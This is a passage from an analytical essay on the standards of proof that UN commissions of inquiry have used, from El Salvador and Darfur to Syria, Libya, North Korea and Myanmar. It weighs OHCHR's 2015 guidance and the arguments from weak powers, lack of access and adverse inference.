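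The wording includes no reason for applying a test for suspects to events as well. A suspect can answer the accusation in court, but usually no trial will decide whether a particular village burned on a particular day, so a commission's finding may be the only one. The commissions most likely borrowed the test for practical reasons. OHCHR staffed most of these inquiries, and a team on a tight deadline would naturally start with the previous team's methods.

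### Gaza in 2009 and Libya in 2011

Some commissions gave no measurable standard. The fact-finding mission on the Gaza conflict of 2008–09, led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone, examined 36 incidents in Gaza and asked whether it had sufficient credible and reliable information to make a finding. This test is nearly circular because the mission did not explain how much information was sufficient. El Salvador's commission had also used the word "sufficient" but had defined it. The Gaza mission did not claim to meet the standard of a criminal trial or try to identify individual offenders.

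The omission became important in April 2011, when Goldstone wrote in the *Washington Post* that later Israeli investigations indicated that Israel had not targeted civilians as a matter of policy. The other three members of the mission publicly stood by the report. Because the mission had never specified how sure it needed to be about intent, outsiders could not easily judge whether the new information undermined a finding. A modest amount of new evidence could have reversed the mission's conclusion if it had thought deliberate targeting only somewhat more likely than not, but much more would have been needed if it had been nearly certain.

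The first Libya report, which the commission presented in June 2011, is even harder to interpret. In the reissued text, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the International Commission of Inquiry to investigate all alleged violations* (2012), the commission wrote that it had informed both the government and the opposition of its "evidentiary standards", but it didn't state them. It said only that it had taken a cautious approach, separated what it had observed or heard first-hand from what others reported, and distinguished its information from evidence fit for criminal proceedings.

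In practice the commission used several levels of certainty. It made firm findings where it had enough first-hand material. It had received individual accounts of rape but could not verify them, so it concluded only that they justified further investigation. It said that it could not yet judge the truth of claims that NATO air strikes had killed civilians, but that it had seen no evidence that NATO had deliberately targeted civilian areas. These distinctions are sensible, but a reader has to piece them together from each chapter's conclusions.

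The commission also said it did not want its caution to suggest that the allegations lacked credibility or were too weak to concern other countries. With a stated standard of proof, it could have explained this more easily by separating the allegations that met the standard from those that merely deserved attention.

### The flotilla mission's members "felt sure"

The strictest wording of the period came from the mission on Israel's May 2010 raid on the Gaza flotilla, in which Israeli forces killed nine passengers. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the international fact-finding mission to investigate violations of international law* (2010), the mission said it decided matters on "the preponderance and quality of the evidence", so that all its members "felt sure of their conclusions".

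This combines two different standards. "Preponderance of the evidence" is the American term for the balance of probabilities, which a claim that is 55 per cent likely would meet. Being sure is a higher standard. English judges have long explained proof beyond reasonable doubt by telling criminal juries to convict only if they are sure of guilt.

The members' careers may explain the mixture. The chairman, Karl Hudson-Phillips, was a retired ICC judge and a former attorney general of Trinidad and Tobago. Desmond de Silva, a British barrister, had been chief prosecutor at the Special Court for Sierra Leone. The third member, Mary Shanthi Dairiam, had worked on women's rights and served on a UN treaty committee. The members worked rather like trial judges, interviewing 112 witnesses and taking their demeanour into account. The mission made a finding only if every member was satisfied, whereas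 a commission that votes can make one despite a member's doubts.

The contradiction disappears if "preponderance and quality" describes how the members weighed the evidence, and "felt sure" describes how confident they had to be before reaching a conclusion. On that reading, the standard was close to beyond reasonable doubt. The mission's conclusions, as the UN Human Rights Council published them, give this reading some support. There the mission described the preponderance of evidence for a humanitarian crisis in Gaza as "far too overwhelming" to permit a contrary opinion, which suggests that the members were using "preponderance" loosely, for the general weight of the evidence.

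Even so, readers might sometimes remember a stronger claim than the one the mission was sure of. It found the killing of at least six passengers consistent with summary execution. It could be sure of that without being sure that anyone was executed, since a wound from close combat may look much the same. Israel also refused to cooperate, so the mission had little evidence from the Israeli side, and it treated the Israeli versions with "extreme caution" where they conflicted with the eyewitnesses it had heard. A demanding standard of proof protects less against error when most of the testimony comes from one side.

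### Libya's balance of probabilities

The commission on Libya first stated a standard in its second report, presented in March 2012. According to the reissued text, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the International Commission of Inquiry on Libya* (2014), the commission used a "balance of probabilities" to determine whether a violation had occurred. It introduced this standard by referring to the cautious approach of its first report, so it may have used the same standard in 2011 without stating it, but the text does not make this clear.

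Experts were recommending this standard at the time. A panel reported by the Geneva Academy (2011) thought commissions of inquiry should not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, since they do not establish individual guilt. It started from the balance of probabilities and wanted a standard flexible enough to use but strict enough for findings to withstand scrutiny.

Many of the Libya findings would have met almost any standard. In August 2011, as Tripoli fell, guards at a warehouse in the city's Yarmouk district threw grenades among their prisoners and fired through the door. The commission interviewed survivors and two guards, who admitted direct or indirect involvement. Its forensic pathologist identified skeletal remains inside the building, and other physical evidence closely matched the testimony. The commission could confirm only 51 survivors among the 157 detainees. When survivors,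 perpetrators and physical remains all support the same account, a commission would reach the same finding under either reasonable grounds or the balance of probabilities.

The standard mattered more for the death of Muammar Qadhafi, the country's former ruler. Rebel fighters captured him wounded but alive on 20 October 2011, and he died in their custody. The authorities refused to give the commission the autopsy report, and its pathologist couldn't determine the cause of death from photographs. The commission received no first-hand account of the death, and the second-hand accounts conflicted. It concluded that it could not confirm an unlawful killing.

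Under a test that accepts any reasonable conclusion, the commission might well have found that the fighters killed him unlawfully. They had captured him alive, and rebels had executed other prisoners in the same city that month. But he might have died of wounds he received before his capture. The balance of probabilities required the commission to decide which explanation was more likely, and it thought it lacked the evidence. Even a commission using reasonable grounds might have hesitated without a first-hand account, so the standard may not have been the only reason this commission did not decide.

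### Syria's change of label

The commission on Syria changed the name of its standard within three months but kept the same definition. In November 2011 it said it was using "reasonable suspicion", which it defined as a reliable body of evidence, consistent with other information, indicating that an incident had occurred. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international commission of inquiry* (2012), from February 2012, included incidents if there were "reasonable grounds to believe that they occurred".

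The commission treated the two standards as identical, since it introduced the February wording by saying that it was applying the standard of its first report. It gave no reason for the new name. Perhaps its lawyers regarded the phrases as interchangeable, as some international lawyers do. "Reasonable grounds to believe" also sounds stronger, and a government accused of shelling its own cities could more easily dismiss a report that stated only a suspicion. But if the definition stayed the same, the new name gave readers no more reason to trust the findings.

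The February report gives more detail on the evidence behind each kind of finding. Each incident rested on at least two consistent and reliable witness accounts, often supported by other evidence. If the commission could not confirm an important incident through eyewitnesses, it could, in exceptional cases, include a credible source's report of it and identify the source. For patterns, it required multiple documented incidents and further corroboration from "verified circumstances", a phrase the Darfur commission had used in its standard for identifying suspects.

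This let the commission report events on which it was not prepared to make findings. In December 2011, for instance, two bombings near the offices of security agencies in Damascus reportedly killed 50 people. The government blamed Al-Qaida, and the commission recorded the accusation without endorsing it. It also reported that the government blamed saboteurs for an explosion on a pipeline near Homs, while opposition activists blamed shelling by the army. Many of the events in the report are therefore not findings.

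The commission's findings on the Houla massacre show how the standard worked as evidence accumulated. More than a hundred people died there in May 2012, many of them women and children in their homes. In June the commission thought that forces loyal to the government might have been responsible for many of the deaths, but it could not rule out other perpetrators. By August it had enough evidence to hold government soldiers and allied militiamen responsible. The August report (UN Human Rights Council, 2012) also found reasonable grounds to believe that organised anti-government groups had committed war crimes, including murder and torture.

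The commission could not have made that last finding in February, however sure it was that rebels had killed people. A war crime requires an armed conflict, which requires the parties to be sufficiently organised. In February the commission could not verify that the rebel groups were, so it did not apply the laws of war at all. Classifying a killing can therefore require evidence beyond what proves that it happened.

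The commission on North Korea kept the phrase "reasonable grounds" in 2014 but added the prudent-person test, which the Syria commission's definition had lacked. It used the same standard to decide whether its findings established crimes against humanity firmly enough to merit a criminal investigation.

### Differences of substance and of label

Syria's change from suspicion to belief is the clearest case in which only the label differed. It was more common for one label to cover different tests. In Timor-Leste, "reasonable suspicion" referred to a person's possible involvement, but in the Congo mapping exercise it referred to whether an event had occurred. "Sufficient" meant more evidence for a finding than against it in El Salvador, an unspecified amount of information in Gaza, and grounds for a presumption in Guinea. The flotilla mission's "preponderance" was probably much stricter than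 the balance of probabilities used in Libya, although lawyers normally treat the two terms as synonyms.

The standards differed in substance more than this confusion might suggest. Suppose four commissions each consider the same allegation that a colonel ordered a massacre. Each has reliable evidence from several sources and thinks it 45 per cent likely that he did. Darfur's commission could put him on its sealed list. El Salvador's commission could not make the finding if its lowest grade meant "more likely than not", and Libya's second report, which used that standard, would have to leave it out. The flotilla mission, which had to be sure, could not make the finding either. If further evidence raised the figure to 65 per cent, the El Salvador and Libya commissions could make the finding, but the flotilla mission still could not.

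Commissions that chose a lower standard did not always make bolder claims. The Darfur commission needed little evidence to list a suspect, but it claimed only that a prosecutor should investigate that person. The El Salvador commission needed more evidence, and it told the public that the people it named were responsible. A standard therefore has to be read together with the wording of the finding. If there is a 45 per cent chance that a colonel ordered a massacre, it can be accurate to say that he "may reasonably be suspected", but theَ statement that he ordered it is more likely false than true.

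It is difficult to check whether the commissions applied the standards they announced. The Darfur commission sealed its evidence for a prosecutor. The El Salvador commission left out references to testimony so that nobody could trace its witnesses, many of whom feared for their lives. An outside reader can compare the definitions and look for inconsistencies in the findings, as with the commander called Amadeo, but usually cannot reassess the evidence.

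## What the 2015 guidance says and how practice settled

By 2014 a new commission could find a precedent for almost any standard of proof. OHCHR was well placed to choose one, since it had staffed most of the earlier inquiries and was updating its manual on how to run them. In the manual, published in 2015, OHCHR ruled out one standard, listed those that commissions had used, and asked future commissions to say which one they were applying. It did not choose "reasonable grounds" as the standard for UN fact-finding, although people sometimes say the manual did.

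### Two pages on the standard of proof

The passage takes up less than two pages and mostly quotes earlier reports. OHCHR begins by excluding proof beyond reasonable doubt because commissions do not establish guilt as courts do. It then reports that commissions have "most commonly adopted" reasonable suspicion or reasonable grounds to believe, and have used the balance of probabilities less often. OHCHR is describing past practice here and does not tell commissions to prefer the more common standards. It also does not explain whether "reasonable suspicion" and "reasonable grounds to believe" are two standards or two names for one.

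OHCHR's only instructions are about disclosing the standard. A commission should state its standard in its methods of work, then state and explain it in its report. In a separate checklist for the terms of reference, which a commission writes for itself at the outset, OHCHR asks for the standard that the commission "has decided to apply", which leaves the choice to the commission. Even this modest advice would have improved the first Libya report, which never stated its standard.

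OHCHR adds that the choice of standard "may depend" on what information a commission is able to obtain. It is unclear whether this means that commissions with poor access have chosen lower standards or that they are allowed to. The first claim is doubtful, because the flotilla mission had no cooperation from Israel and still adopted the strictest wording of the period.

Read as permission, the guidance fits badly with the timetable in the same manual. OHCHR calls agreement on detailed terms of reference the first step in a commission's work, so the commission is supposed to settle its standard before it knows whether the government will let it in or who will talk to it. Sometimes it can predict this, as with North Korea, which nobody expected to issue visas. Otherwise, a commission that wanted its standard to reflect its access would have to revise the standard partway through, when it already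 knew which findings each option would allow. Suppose a commission starts with the balance of probabilities, fails to get into the country, ends up 45 per cent sure that the army shelled a hospital, and then switches to reasonable grounds. It would struggle to convince the army that it had switched only because of poor access.

OHCHR also leaves open what the standard applies to. It divides a commission's analysis into three parts: whether an incident happened, whether it broke the law, and which entities or individuals were responsible. It introduces the standards of proof as applying to "a finding of fact", which is the first part. But three of its examples, from Darfur, Timor-Leste and Guinea, concern the responsibility of individuals. If a commission uses reasonable grounds to find that a massacre took place, the manual does not specify whether it should use the same standard to find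 that the massacre was a crime against humanity, or that a particular general ordered it.

### The model rules of procedure

An annex to the manual contains 23 model rules of procedure, which OHCHR developed from a set dating from 1970. None of them sets a standard of proof or requires a commission to choose one, so a commission that used the rules without the main text could finish its inquiry without a standard. Rule 2 lists what the terms of reference should specify, including the period, the territory, the people and subjects covered, the legal framework and the methods of work, but it does not include the standard of proof.

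Besides setting a standard of proof, a commission needs to decide how many of its members must find it met. Under rule 11, members try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by a majority of those present and voting. The rules do not require the report to disclose a disagreement, so readers may never learn that one member considered a finding unproven.

Rule 13 comes closest to prescribing a standard of proof. It requires an inquiry to follow international standards and "best practices on human rights fact-finding and investigations" that the UN has developed. A lawyer looking for the UN's practice on the standard of proof will probably consult the same manual and read that most commissions used reasonable suspicion or reasonable grounds. The most common practice may not be the best one, but someone drafting terms of reference in a hurry has little reason to consider the difference.

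### Wilkinson's count

Stephen Wilkinson, whose Geneva Academy study attached percentages to the standards, reached a different conclusion at about the same time. He recommended that commissions start from the balance of probabilities, which they could then raise or lower depending on the circumstances. The Academy dates the study to 2014, although some citations give an earlier year. OHCHR's manual mentions that the Security Council took up North Korea in December 2014, so OHCHR was still editing the text that month. The manual's passage on the standard of proof cites only the inquiries' own reports.

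The two also disagreed about what commissions had been doing. Wilkinson counted at least seven of nine cases as using the balance of probabilities. OHCHR looked at partly the same practice and concluded that the lower standards were more common. They probably differed because few of the reports used standard legal terms, so anyone counting them had to interpret them first, though one of the two may have made a mistake.

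How strongly the manual's examples favor standards below the balance of probabilities depends on interpretation. Of the nine bodies OHCHR quotes, six used the language of suspicion or reasonable grounds: Darfur, Timor-Leste, Guinea, the Congo mapping exercise, Syria and North Korea. OHCHR places two, the flotilla mission and Libya, under the balance of probabilities, and gives the Gaza mission no label. However, the tests from Darfur, Timor-Leste and Guinea were for identifying suspects. Without them, the count for findings about events is three to two in favor of the lower standards, with Gaza unclassified. The flotilla mission is also an odd example of the balance of probabilities, because its members had to feel sure of their conclusions.

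A different reader could conclude from the same list that seven of the nine used at least the balance of probabilities. The Congo team wanted material tending to show that an incident "did happen", and the Syria commission wanted evidence indicating that it had occurred. Both can reasonably mean that the incident was probable. The ordinarily prudent person in the North Korea standard might refuse to believe something he considered unlikely, and the Gaza mission might have thought its information "sufficient" only when a finding was more likely true than false. Libya and the flotilla mission bring the count to six, and Darfur makes seven if it is judged by its firm findings about burned villages instead of its sealed list of suspects. Wilkinson's nine cases may not have been these nine, but a careful reader of this list could arrive at either his total or OHCHR's.

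Nine reports are also a small sample of the nearly 50 inquiries that OHCHR had supported or fielded by then, and OHCHR may have had others in mind when it wrote "most commonly". But any such tally can cover only the commissions that stated their standard.

Wilkinson's starting point has the advantage that a commission deciding which explanation is more likely must examine the alternatives, even after finding good support for one. There is also a good case for varying the standard, because some wrong findings do more harm than others. Being 60 per cent sure that police shot protesters may be enough to publish that they did, but it is a weak basis for naming the officer who gave the order.

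If a commission can change its standard of proof during an inquiry, an accused government can say that it lowered the standard until the evidence met it, and two commissions with identical evidence may settle on different standards. El Salvador's fixed grades avoid most of these problems because they let a commission express more or less confidence in a finding without changing the rules. The balance of probabilities is also hard to apply when only one side has given its account. A commission that has heard only from victims may be unable to say how likely the army's explanation is, because the army has not given one.

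### How the wording passed from report to report

Later commissions mostly followed the practice that OHCHR had described rather than Wilkinson's recommendation. The way the UN organises inquiries made this likely, because OHCHR remains in place when commissioners change. Under the model rules, the High Commissioner selects the secretariat's staff, who carry out the research and investigations and draft reports at the members' request. OHCHR describes itself as the "repository of institutional memory" for these bodies and provides a shared web platform, an interview database and a template for filing documents, with places for terms of reference and methodological tools. A new team would therefore normally start from its predecessors' text.

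The five definitions in the table are good evidence of copying, because each begins by requiring a body of reliable material that is consistent with something else and ends with what that material must achieve.

| Inquiry | Material required | Consistent with | What the material must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darfur, 2005 | Reliable body of material | Other verified circumstances | Tend to show that a person may reasonably be suspected of involvement |
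| Congo mapping exercise, 2010 | Reliable body of material | Other verified circumstances | Tend to show that an incident happened |
| Syria, 2012 | Reliable body of evidence | Other information | Indicate that an incident occurred |
| North Korea, 2014 | Reliable body of information | Other material | Give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe it |
| Myanmar, 2018 | Sufficient and reliable body of primary information | Other information | Allow an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably conclude it |

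The formula changed in two ways as it was reused. The material at first had to support only suspicion of a person, but later had to support a prudent person's conclusion about an event, which is more demanding. The consistency requirement became weaker. In the Darfur and Congo definitions, the material had to be consistent with other *verified* circumstances, but from Syria onwards it had to be consistent only with other information or material, which might itself be unconfirmed. None of the definitions includes a reason for either change. The changes look like small edits that accumulated as successive drafters each improved a borrowed sentence.

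### The Myanmar mission of 2018

The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar investigated alleged abuses by government forces and armed groups in Rakhine, Kachin and Shan States. In 2018 it reported that it had used the "reasonable grounds" standard, "consistent with the practice of United Nations fact-finding bodies". The mission was justifying its choice by common practice, which OHCHR had described three years earlier.

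The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar also said that it had followed the best practices in OHCHR's manual, and it promised to respect best practices "for human rights fact-finding, as developed by the United Nations", which is nearly the wording of model rule 13. The mission relied on the manual for its methods and on the practice of other bodies for its standard of proof. It did not claim that OHCHR had prescribed reasonable grounds. But it discusses its methods and its standard in neighbouring paragraphs, so a quick reader could easily conclude that both came from the manual. Passages like this may be the source of the mistaken account of the manual.

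The mission did most of what OHCHR had asked by stating and defining its standard, but it was less successful at explaining why it required that much proof and no more. Other bodies' use of the same standard is a weak reason, because a commission that took its standard from an earlier one adds little to the case for it. The same problem arises under OHCHR's own corroboration rule, where a second witness adds nothing if he is repeating what the first one told him.

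The new definition was still an improvement. The commission on North Korea could make a finding when a prudent person would have *reason to believe* something, whereas the Myanmar mission needed information that would let such a person reasonably *conclude* it. Although the mission presented its standard as the usual one, its wording fits the stricter reading of "reasonable grounds" better, and that reading is close to the balance of probabilities. Some doubt remains because the information need only "allow" the conclusion, and the same information might allow a different one.

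The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar also specified the evidence behind each kind of finding:

- An individual case needed one credible first-hand source and at least one other credible, independent source.
- Major incidents, such as those in Rakhine State, rested on the accounts of multiple eyewitnesses and victims.
- A pattern of conduct needed several credible first-hand sources, supported by the rest of the information.
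- For torture and sexual violence, one credible first-hand account could be enough if it passed checks like those in OHCHR's corroboration rule, such as fitting the pattern of similar incidents.

The rule for individual cases is the more lenient version of OHCHR's. The rule for torture and sexual violence risks circular reasoning, because investigators could accept an account because it fits a pattern and then count it as further evidence of that pattern. The risk is small when enough independently confirmed cases establish the pattern first.

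In a few places the mission included information that did not meet its standard, and it said so each time. This amounted to an unnamed second, lower grade. Such a grade is useful to a body with a single standard, which would otherwise have to leave out important information or overstate it.

It is less clear how the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar applied the standard to individuals. The Human Rights Council wanted "full accountability for perpetrators", so the mission tried to identify them. Yet its definition of reasonable grounds refers to cases, incidents and patterns of conduct, not to the responsibility of a named person. The mission named the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and five other officers, and called for their investigation and prosecution. Like the Darfur commission's list, this fell short of a finding of guilt, but the mission published its names, whereas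 the Darfur list was sealed.

### Guidance on naming individuals

Myanmar was one of many such assignments. According to OHCHR's *Who's Responsible?* (2018), UN organs were increasingly asking investigations to identify the people behind violations. Its foreword says investigators were gathering information on people from the lowest ranks of the security forces upwards. OHCHR published this second set of guidance to help with the legal and practical difficulties. Its chapters cover whether to identify individuals at all, how to collect and analyse information about them, how to make the most of that information, and how to compile dossiers.

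Choosing a standard of proof is particularly difficult here because investigators can use the same information in a confidential dossier or a public accusation. A single standard would be too strict for the dossier or too lenient for the accusation. A dossier can help a prosecutor decide where to look even if the person in it is probably innocent. A public accusation can end people's careers or endanger them before any court hears them.

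Like the 2015 manual, the new guidance draws on the practice of earlier investigations, but it is more prescriptive. OHCHR sets out minimum steps that every investigative body should complete and adds further measures for those able to take them. The annexes include extracts from an investigation plan, sample guidance for interviewers and tools for mapping chains of command. Such documents can spread a practice more effectively than arguments for it, because a team that receives a sample plan in its first week will probably use it. The next edition of the guidance can then draw on that team's work as further practice.

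### "Believe" and "conclude"

By the 2020s, "reasonable grounds" had become the usual standard of proof. The fact-finding missions on Venezuela, Iran and Sudan used the wording "reasonable grounds to believe", as did OHCHR's 2025 report on the killing of protesters in Bangladesh. The commissions on Ukraine and on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel used "reasonable grounds to conclude".

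Changing "believe" to "conclude" does little by itself to clarify the standard, because "reasonable grounds to conclude" is open to the same two readings as "reasonable grounds to believe". "Conclude" does sound more demanding, since people usually weigh the alternatives before reaching a conclusion but can believe things on very little evidence. Still, a commission's definition is a better guide to its standard than the verb it uses.

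One UN report from this period used more than one standard of proof. In early 2024 Pramila Patten, the Secretary-General's special representative on sexual violence in conflict, led a team to Israel to look into reports of sexual violence during the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The team, which was not a commission of inquiry, found reasonable grounds to believe that such violence had occurred in several places during the attack, and "clear and convincing information" that some hostages had suffered it in Gaza. It also judged at least two widely repeated allegations to be unfounded. Readers could see which conclusion rested on the stronger evidence, as they could in the El Salvador report three decades earlier.

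The later inquiries suggest that commissions settled on reasonable grounds more because earlier ones had used it than because they faced similar obstacles. If each had chosen a standard to suit its circumstances, those with better access should have tended to choose stricter ones. The Libya commission did use the balance of probabilities in 2012, after working inside the country. But OHCHR used reasonable grounds in Bangladesh, even though the interim government had invited it to investigate. The commission on Ukraine also used reasonable grounds. It could work in government-held territory but had no cooperation from Russia.

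The link to criminal law probably also helped make the phrase popular, since a commission that hopes for prosecutions has a reason to borrow the wording of the ICC's arrest-warrant test. The definitions, however, came largely from other commissions. Vagueness may have been another attraction, because three commissioners can, perhaps without realising it, disagree about whether "reasonable grounds" means more or less than 50 per cent and still sign the same report.

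## The argument from weak powers and lack of access

The reasonable grounds standard may suit commissions even if they adopted it largely by copying one another. One defence of the standard is that commissions lack the legal powers to collect better evidence, and another is that the governments under investigation often keep them out. Lawyers often treat these as one argument, but a commission can have one problem without the other. The Darfur commission, for example, had almost no powers, but the government let it in.

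### What the Darfur commission could not do

In its United Nations report, the Darfur commission explained that it could not subpoena witnesses, order searches or seizures, or ask a judge for arrest warrants. It could rely only on the duty of Sudan's government and the rebels to cooperate. "In view of the limitations inherent in its powers", it decided that it could not meet the standard for a criminal conviction or for confirming an indictment. Its reasoning can be set out as follows:

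1. A commission cannot summon witnesses, search buildings or seize documents.
2. Without these powers, it cannot collect enough evidence to meet a criminal court's standard.
3. A body should use a standard that it can meet.
4. Therefore, a commission should use a lower standard than a criminal court.

The first premise is true, and the lack of powers mattered in Darfur. Sudan's First Vice-President promised the commission the minutes of the security committees in Darfur's three states. The three governors then told the commission that no minutes existed, though reliable sources told it that they did. The defence minister promised records of military flights since February 2003, but the commission received an incomplete set after several requests. A body with search powers might have sent officers to collect the missing records.

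The second premise is true of only some findings. The commission called the mass displacement and the destruction of villages irrefutable, and investigators don't need subpoena powers to see that a village has burned down. Minutes and flight records matter much more for identifying who ordered the attack, and the commission used the argument only when choosing its test for identifying suspects.

The third premise is the weakest, because a commission with weak evidence could keep its standard and make fewer findings. Similarly, a doctor at a rural clinic without a scanner cannot diagnose a brain tumour to a hospital's standard. The doctor should make fewer diagnoses and refer more patients, rather than diagnose tumours from a headache alone.

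The ICC has faced a similar problem. It has more formal powers, but it has no police force and depends on governments to carry out its requests. In 2014 its Prosecutor dropped the case against Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, because she lacked the evidence to prove it. She blamed the Kenyan government for withholding records, but the standard for convicting him stayed the same.

The Darfur commission can defend its standard of proof by saying that its sealed list was a referral to a prosecutor, which requires less evidence than a finding. A commission that declares that a massacre took place cannot make that defense.

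Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would rule out proof beyond reasonable doubt but none of the lower standards. The Darfur commission did not discuss the balance of probabilities when it explained its choice. A body can often apply that standard to whatever evidence it has, because it only has to decide whether a claim is more likely true than false.

### Three months and thirteen experts

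The Darfur commission also lacked time and staff. It first met on 25 October 2004 and had to report by 25 January 2005. Its budget allowed for at most 13 investigators, lawyers, military analysts and forensic experts to cover a region of about 250,000 square kilometres and some 6 million people. The team had to deal with more than 20,000 pages of material.

The commission listed these limits as difficulties but did not use them to justify its standard. *Report on Digitally Derived Evidence Used in UN Human Rights Fact-Finding Missions* (Ali, de La Bourdonnaye and colleagues, 2020) goes further and gives shortage of time, limited mandates and lack of enforcement powers as reasons why missions cannot examine evidence as courts do.

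A lack of time and money is a poor reason for a lower standard of proof, because the UN decides how much of each a commission gets. If a shortage of investigators justified findings on weaker evidence, the UN could lower the standard by cutting a commission's budget, and a government accused of massacres could fairly object to that.

The commission on the Central African Republic responded to a shortage of time by limiting its findings. *Navigating between principle and pragmatism* (Harwood, 2018) reports that the commission visited six refugee camps and met 198 victims in four days. It judged this too little time to build the trust that interviews about sexual violence require, so it said it had been unable to investigate sexual violence there and recommended that investigators with more time and resources do so. This left a serious gap in its report, but the commission told readers about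 it. Hurried interviews would have produced more findings, but readers would have had less reason to believe them.

### When a government refuses entry

Syria in 2011 is the best case for the argument from lack of access. The Human Rights Council created a commission of inquiry in August. In December its chair, Paulo Pinheiro, told the Council that the government had refused to let the commission into the country or meet with it (UN Geneva, 2011). He also cited reliable sources who said that state forces had killed 307 children, 56 of them in November, the deadliest month up to then.

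The commission had not waited for permission to enter. It announced on 28 November that Syria's army and security forces had committed crimes against humanity, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Syria* (2011). A defender of its low standard could argue like this:

1. A government that keeps a commission out controls much of the best evidence about what its forces did.
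2. With less evidence, a commission can make fewer findings under a high standard.
3. Therefore, under a high standard, a government can avoid findings by keeping the commission out.
4. Governments should not benefit from obstruction, so commissions should use a lower standard.

The first three steps are largely right. Refugees can describe an attack, but they have seldom seen the orders, so obstruction most benefits the people who gave them. The last step is harder to accept, because evidence that a government withholds may help or harm its case. An army's records might show that it shelled a hospital deliberately, or that a rebel mortar team was firing from the hospital's car park.

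Suppose a commission working from outside a country examines 100 incidents there and is 45 per cent sure, in each case, that the army was responsible. If it makes no findings, the army escapes blame for about 45 incidents it was responsible for. A standard low enough to allow all 100 findings would stop the government from benefiting from obstruction in those cases, but it would also blame the army for about 55 incidents it was not responsible for.

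Commissions normally announce one standard for everyone, so a lower standard also affects parties that did not obstruct the investigation. In Darfur, the rebels let the commission move freely through the areas they controlled, yet it applied the same low standard to rebel suspects as to officials whose government had withheld records. If the purpose is to keep parties from benefiting from obstruction, the lower standard should apply only to those that obstruct. Governments would then also have a reason to cooperate, because findings against them would have to meet a stricter standard if they shared their records.

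### Reporting while abuses continue

Making fewer findings does harm when people are still being killed. A historian who lacks evidence can wait for the archives to open, but a commission investigating ongoing killings has less time. The Syrian government that refused entry in 2011 did not fall until December 2024, so a commission that waited for a more cooperative government would have waited thirteen years.

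The Syria commission's early conclusion was also correct. In 2022 a German court convicted Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, of crimes against humanity in Damascus in 2011 and 2012. The court had to apply the criminal standard of proof, and it had evidence that the commission could not have obtained in three months. One success does not show that the commission's standard was reliable, but if the commission had stayed silent, the world would have lost a correct early finding.

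It is less clear how much the early report achieved. A quick finding is most valuable when someone is able and willing to act on it. At the Human Rights Council's December session, UN Geneva reported, the UN's independent human rights experts strongly encouraged the Security Council to refer Syria to the ICC, but Russia and China vetoed a referral when it came to a vote in 2014. The killing also continued. The commission's next report, which the Human Rights Council received in February 2012, described a situation that had "deteriorated significantly since November 2011".

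Urgency is also separate from lack of access. The Darfur commission was inside the country and still had good reason to hurry, because attacks on villages continued while it worked. A commission that cannot enter a country might be investigating killings from twenty years ago and have no reason to hurry. If urgency justifies a lower standard, it does so whether or not the government cooperates.

A commission can also publish quickly without presenting a suspicion as a fact. The Syria commission announced crimes against humanity while its stated standard was only reasonable suspicion. It could have published just as quickly and said which incidents it thought probable and which it only suspected, as El Salvador's commission had done by grading its findings. The Security Council would then have had a better idea of how far to rely on each finding.

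### Adverse inference

A commission can also respond to obstruction by treating the refusal to provide information as evidence, which lawyers call drawing an *adverse inference*. If a hotel refuses to show the police its camera footage from the night of a theft, the police may reasonably suspect that the footage shows something embarrassing.

Arbitrators and the European Court of Human Rights draw such inferences, as Harwood explains. When only the state knows what happened and the facts create a strong presumption of a violation, the court may require the state to provide "a satisfactory and convincing explanation". The court nominally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so it has found a way to deal with obstructive governments without lowering its standard. The argument from lack of access assumes that a fact-finder cannot do this.

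An adverse inference changes the estimated probability of a claim, while a lower standard of proof reduces the probability required for a finding. How much a refusal should change the estimate depends on whether an innocent government would also have refused. Suppose a commission is 45 per cent sure that an army shelled a hospital, the army refuses to release its firing records, and a guilty army would refuse 90 per cent of the time.

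| How often an innocent army would refuse | Probability of guilt before the refusal | Probability after the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 45 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 45 per cent | Just under 50 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 45 per cent | 45 per cent |

In the first row, the refusal raises the probability of the claim well above the balance of probabilities. In the last row it has no effect, because guilty and innocent armies refuse equally often. A commission doesn't know these rates for real governments, but it can still ask whether there is an innocent reason for the silence. Armies routinely keep targeting information secret, and some governments refuse to cooperate because they consider an inquiry biased. Harwood describes several mandates that covered only Israel's conduct or assumed that it had broken the law, so Israel's refusals to cooperate with those inquiries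 are weaker evidence than they would otherwise be.

Richard Goldstone's 2009 mission on Gaza shows how an inference from silence can go wrong. According to Harwood, the mission made some findings "in the absence of any information refuting the allegations", and it concluded that Israel had a policy of intentionally attacking civilians. Israel objected that the mission had not seen sensitive intelligence that Israel did not feel able to share. Goldstone replied that nobody could fairly blame the mission for lacking facts the Israeli government had failed to provide. In 2011 he withdrew his support for the conclusion about Israeli policy, writing that the mission had had no evidence for "any other reasonable conclusion".

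Goldstone's explanation is a fair defence of the mission's conduct, but it also points to a problem with the mission's method. Having no evidence for another explanation is different from having evidence against it. If only one side in a war provides information, its explanation may be the only one with any support, so even a strict test can be easy to pass.

The commission on North Korea was more careful. It was comfortable drawing inferences because it had repeatedly invited the authorities to give their side. It also sent them its draft findings and asked for comments and factual corrections, but received none. A government that ignores a specific accusation after a chance to correct it in private has fewer innocent explanations for its silence than one that refuses to deal with an inquiry from the start.

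Lawyers disagree about whether commissions should draw adverse inferences. Liesbeth Zegveld, cited by Harwood, points out that an inquiry's report cannot convict anyone and only provides grounds for an investigation. Frédéric Mégret warns that adverse findings must follow from the best interpretation of the evidence and not become a way of "punishing" a state for refusing to cooperate. He also thinks commissions should give states an incentive to cooperate, since a state can call a report biased whether or not it cooperated.

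Mégret's condition is right, and an adverse inference can meet it more easily than a lower standard can. A commission can limit the inference to the point on which the government withheld evidence, explain why the silence is suspicious, and drop the inference if the government produces the records. A lower standard applies to every finding in the report, including those the missing records could not have affected.

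### Access compared with the standard chosen

None of these commissions had a court's powers, so the lack of powers cannot explain why they chose different standards. Access did vary, but if it determined the standard, commissions that governments kept out should have used lower standards than those they let in.

| Body | Access | Standard |
|---|---|---|
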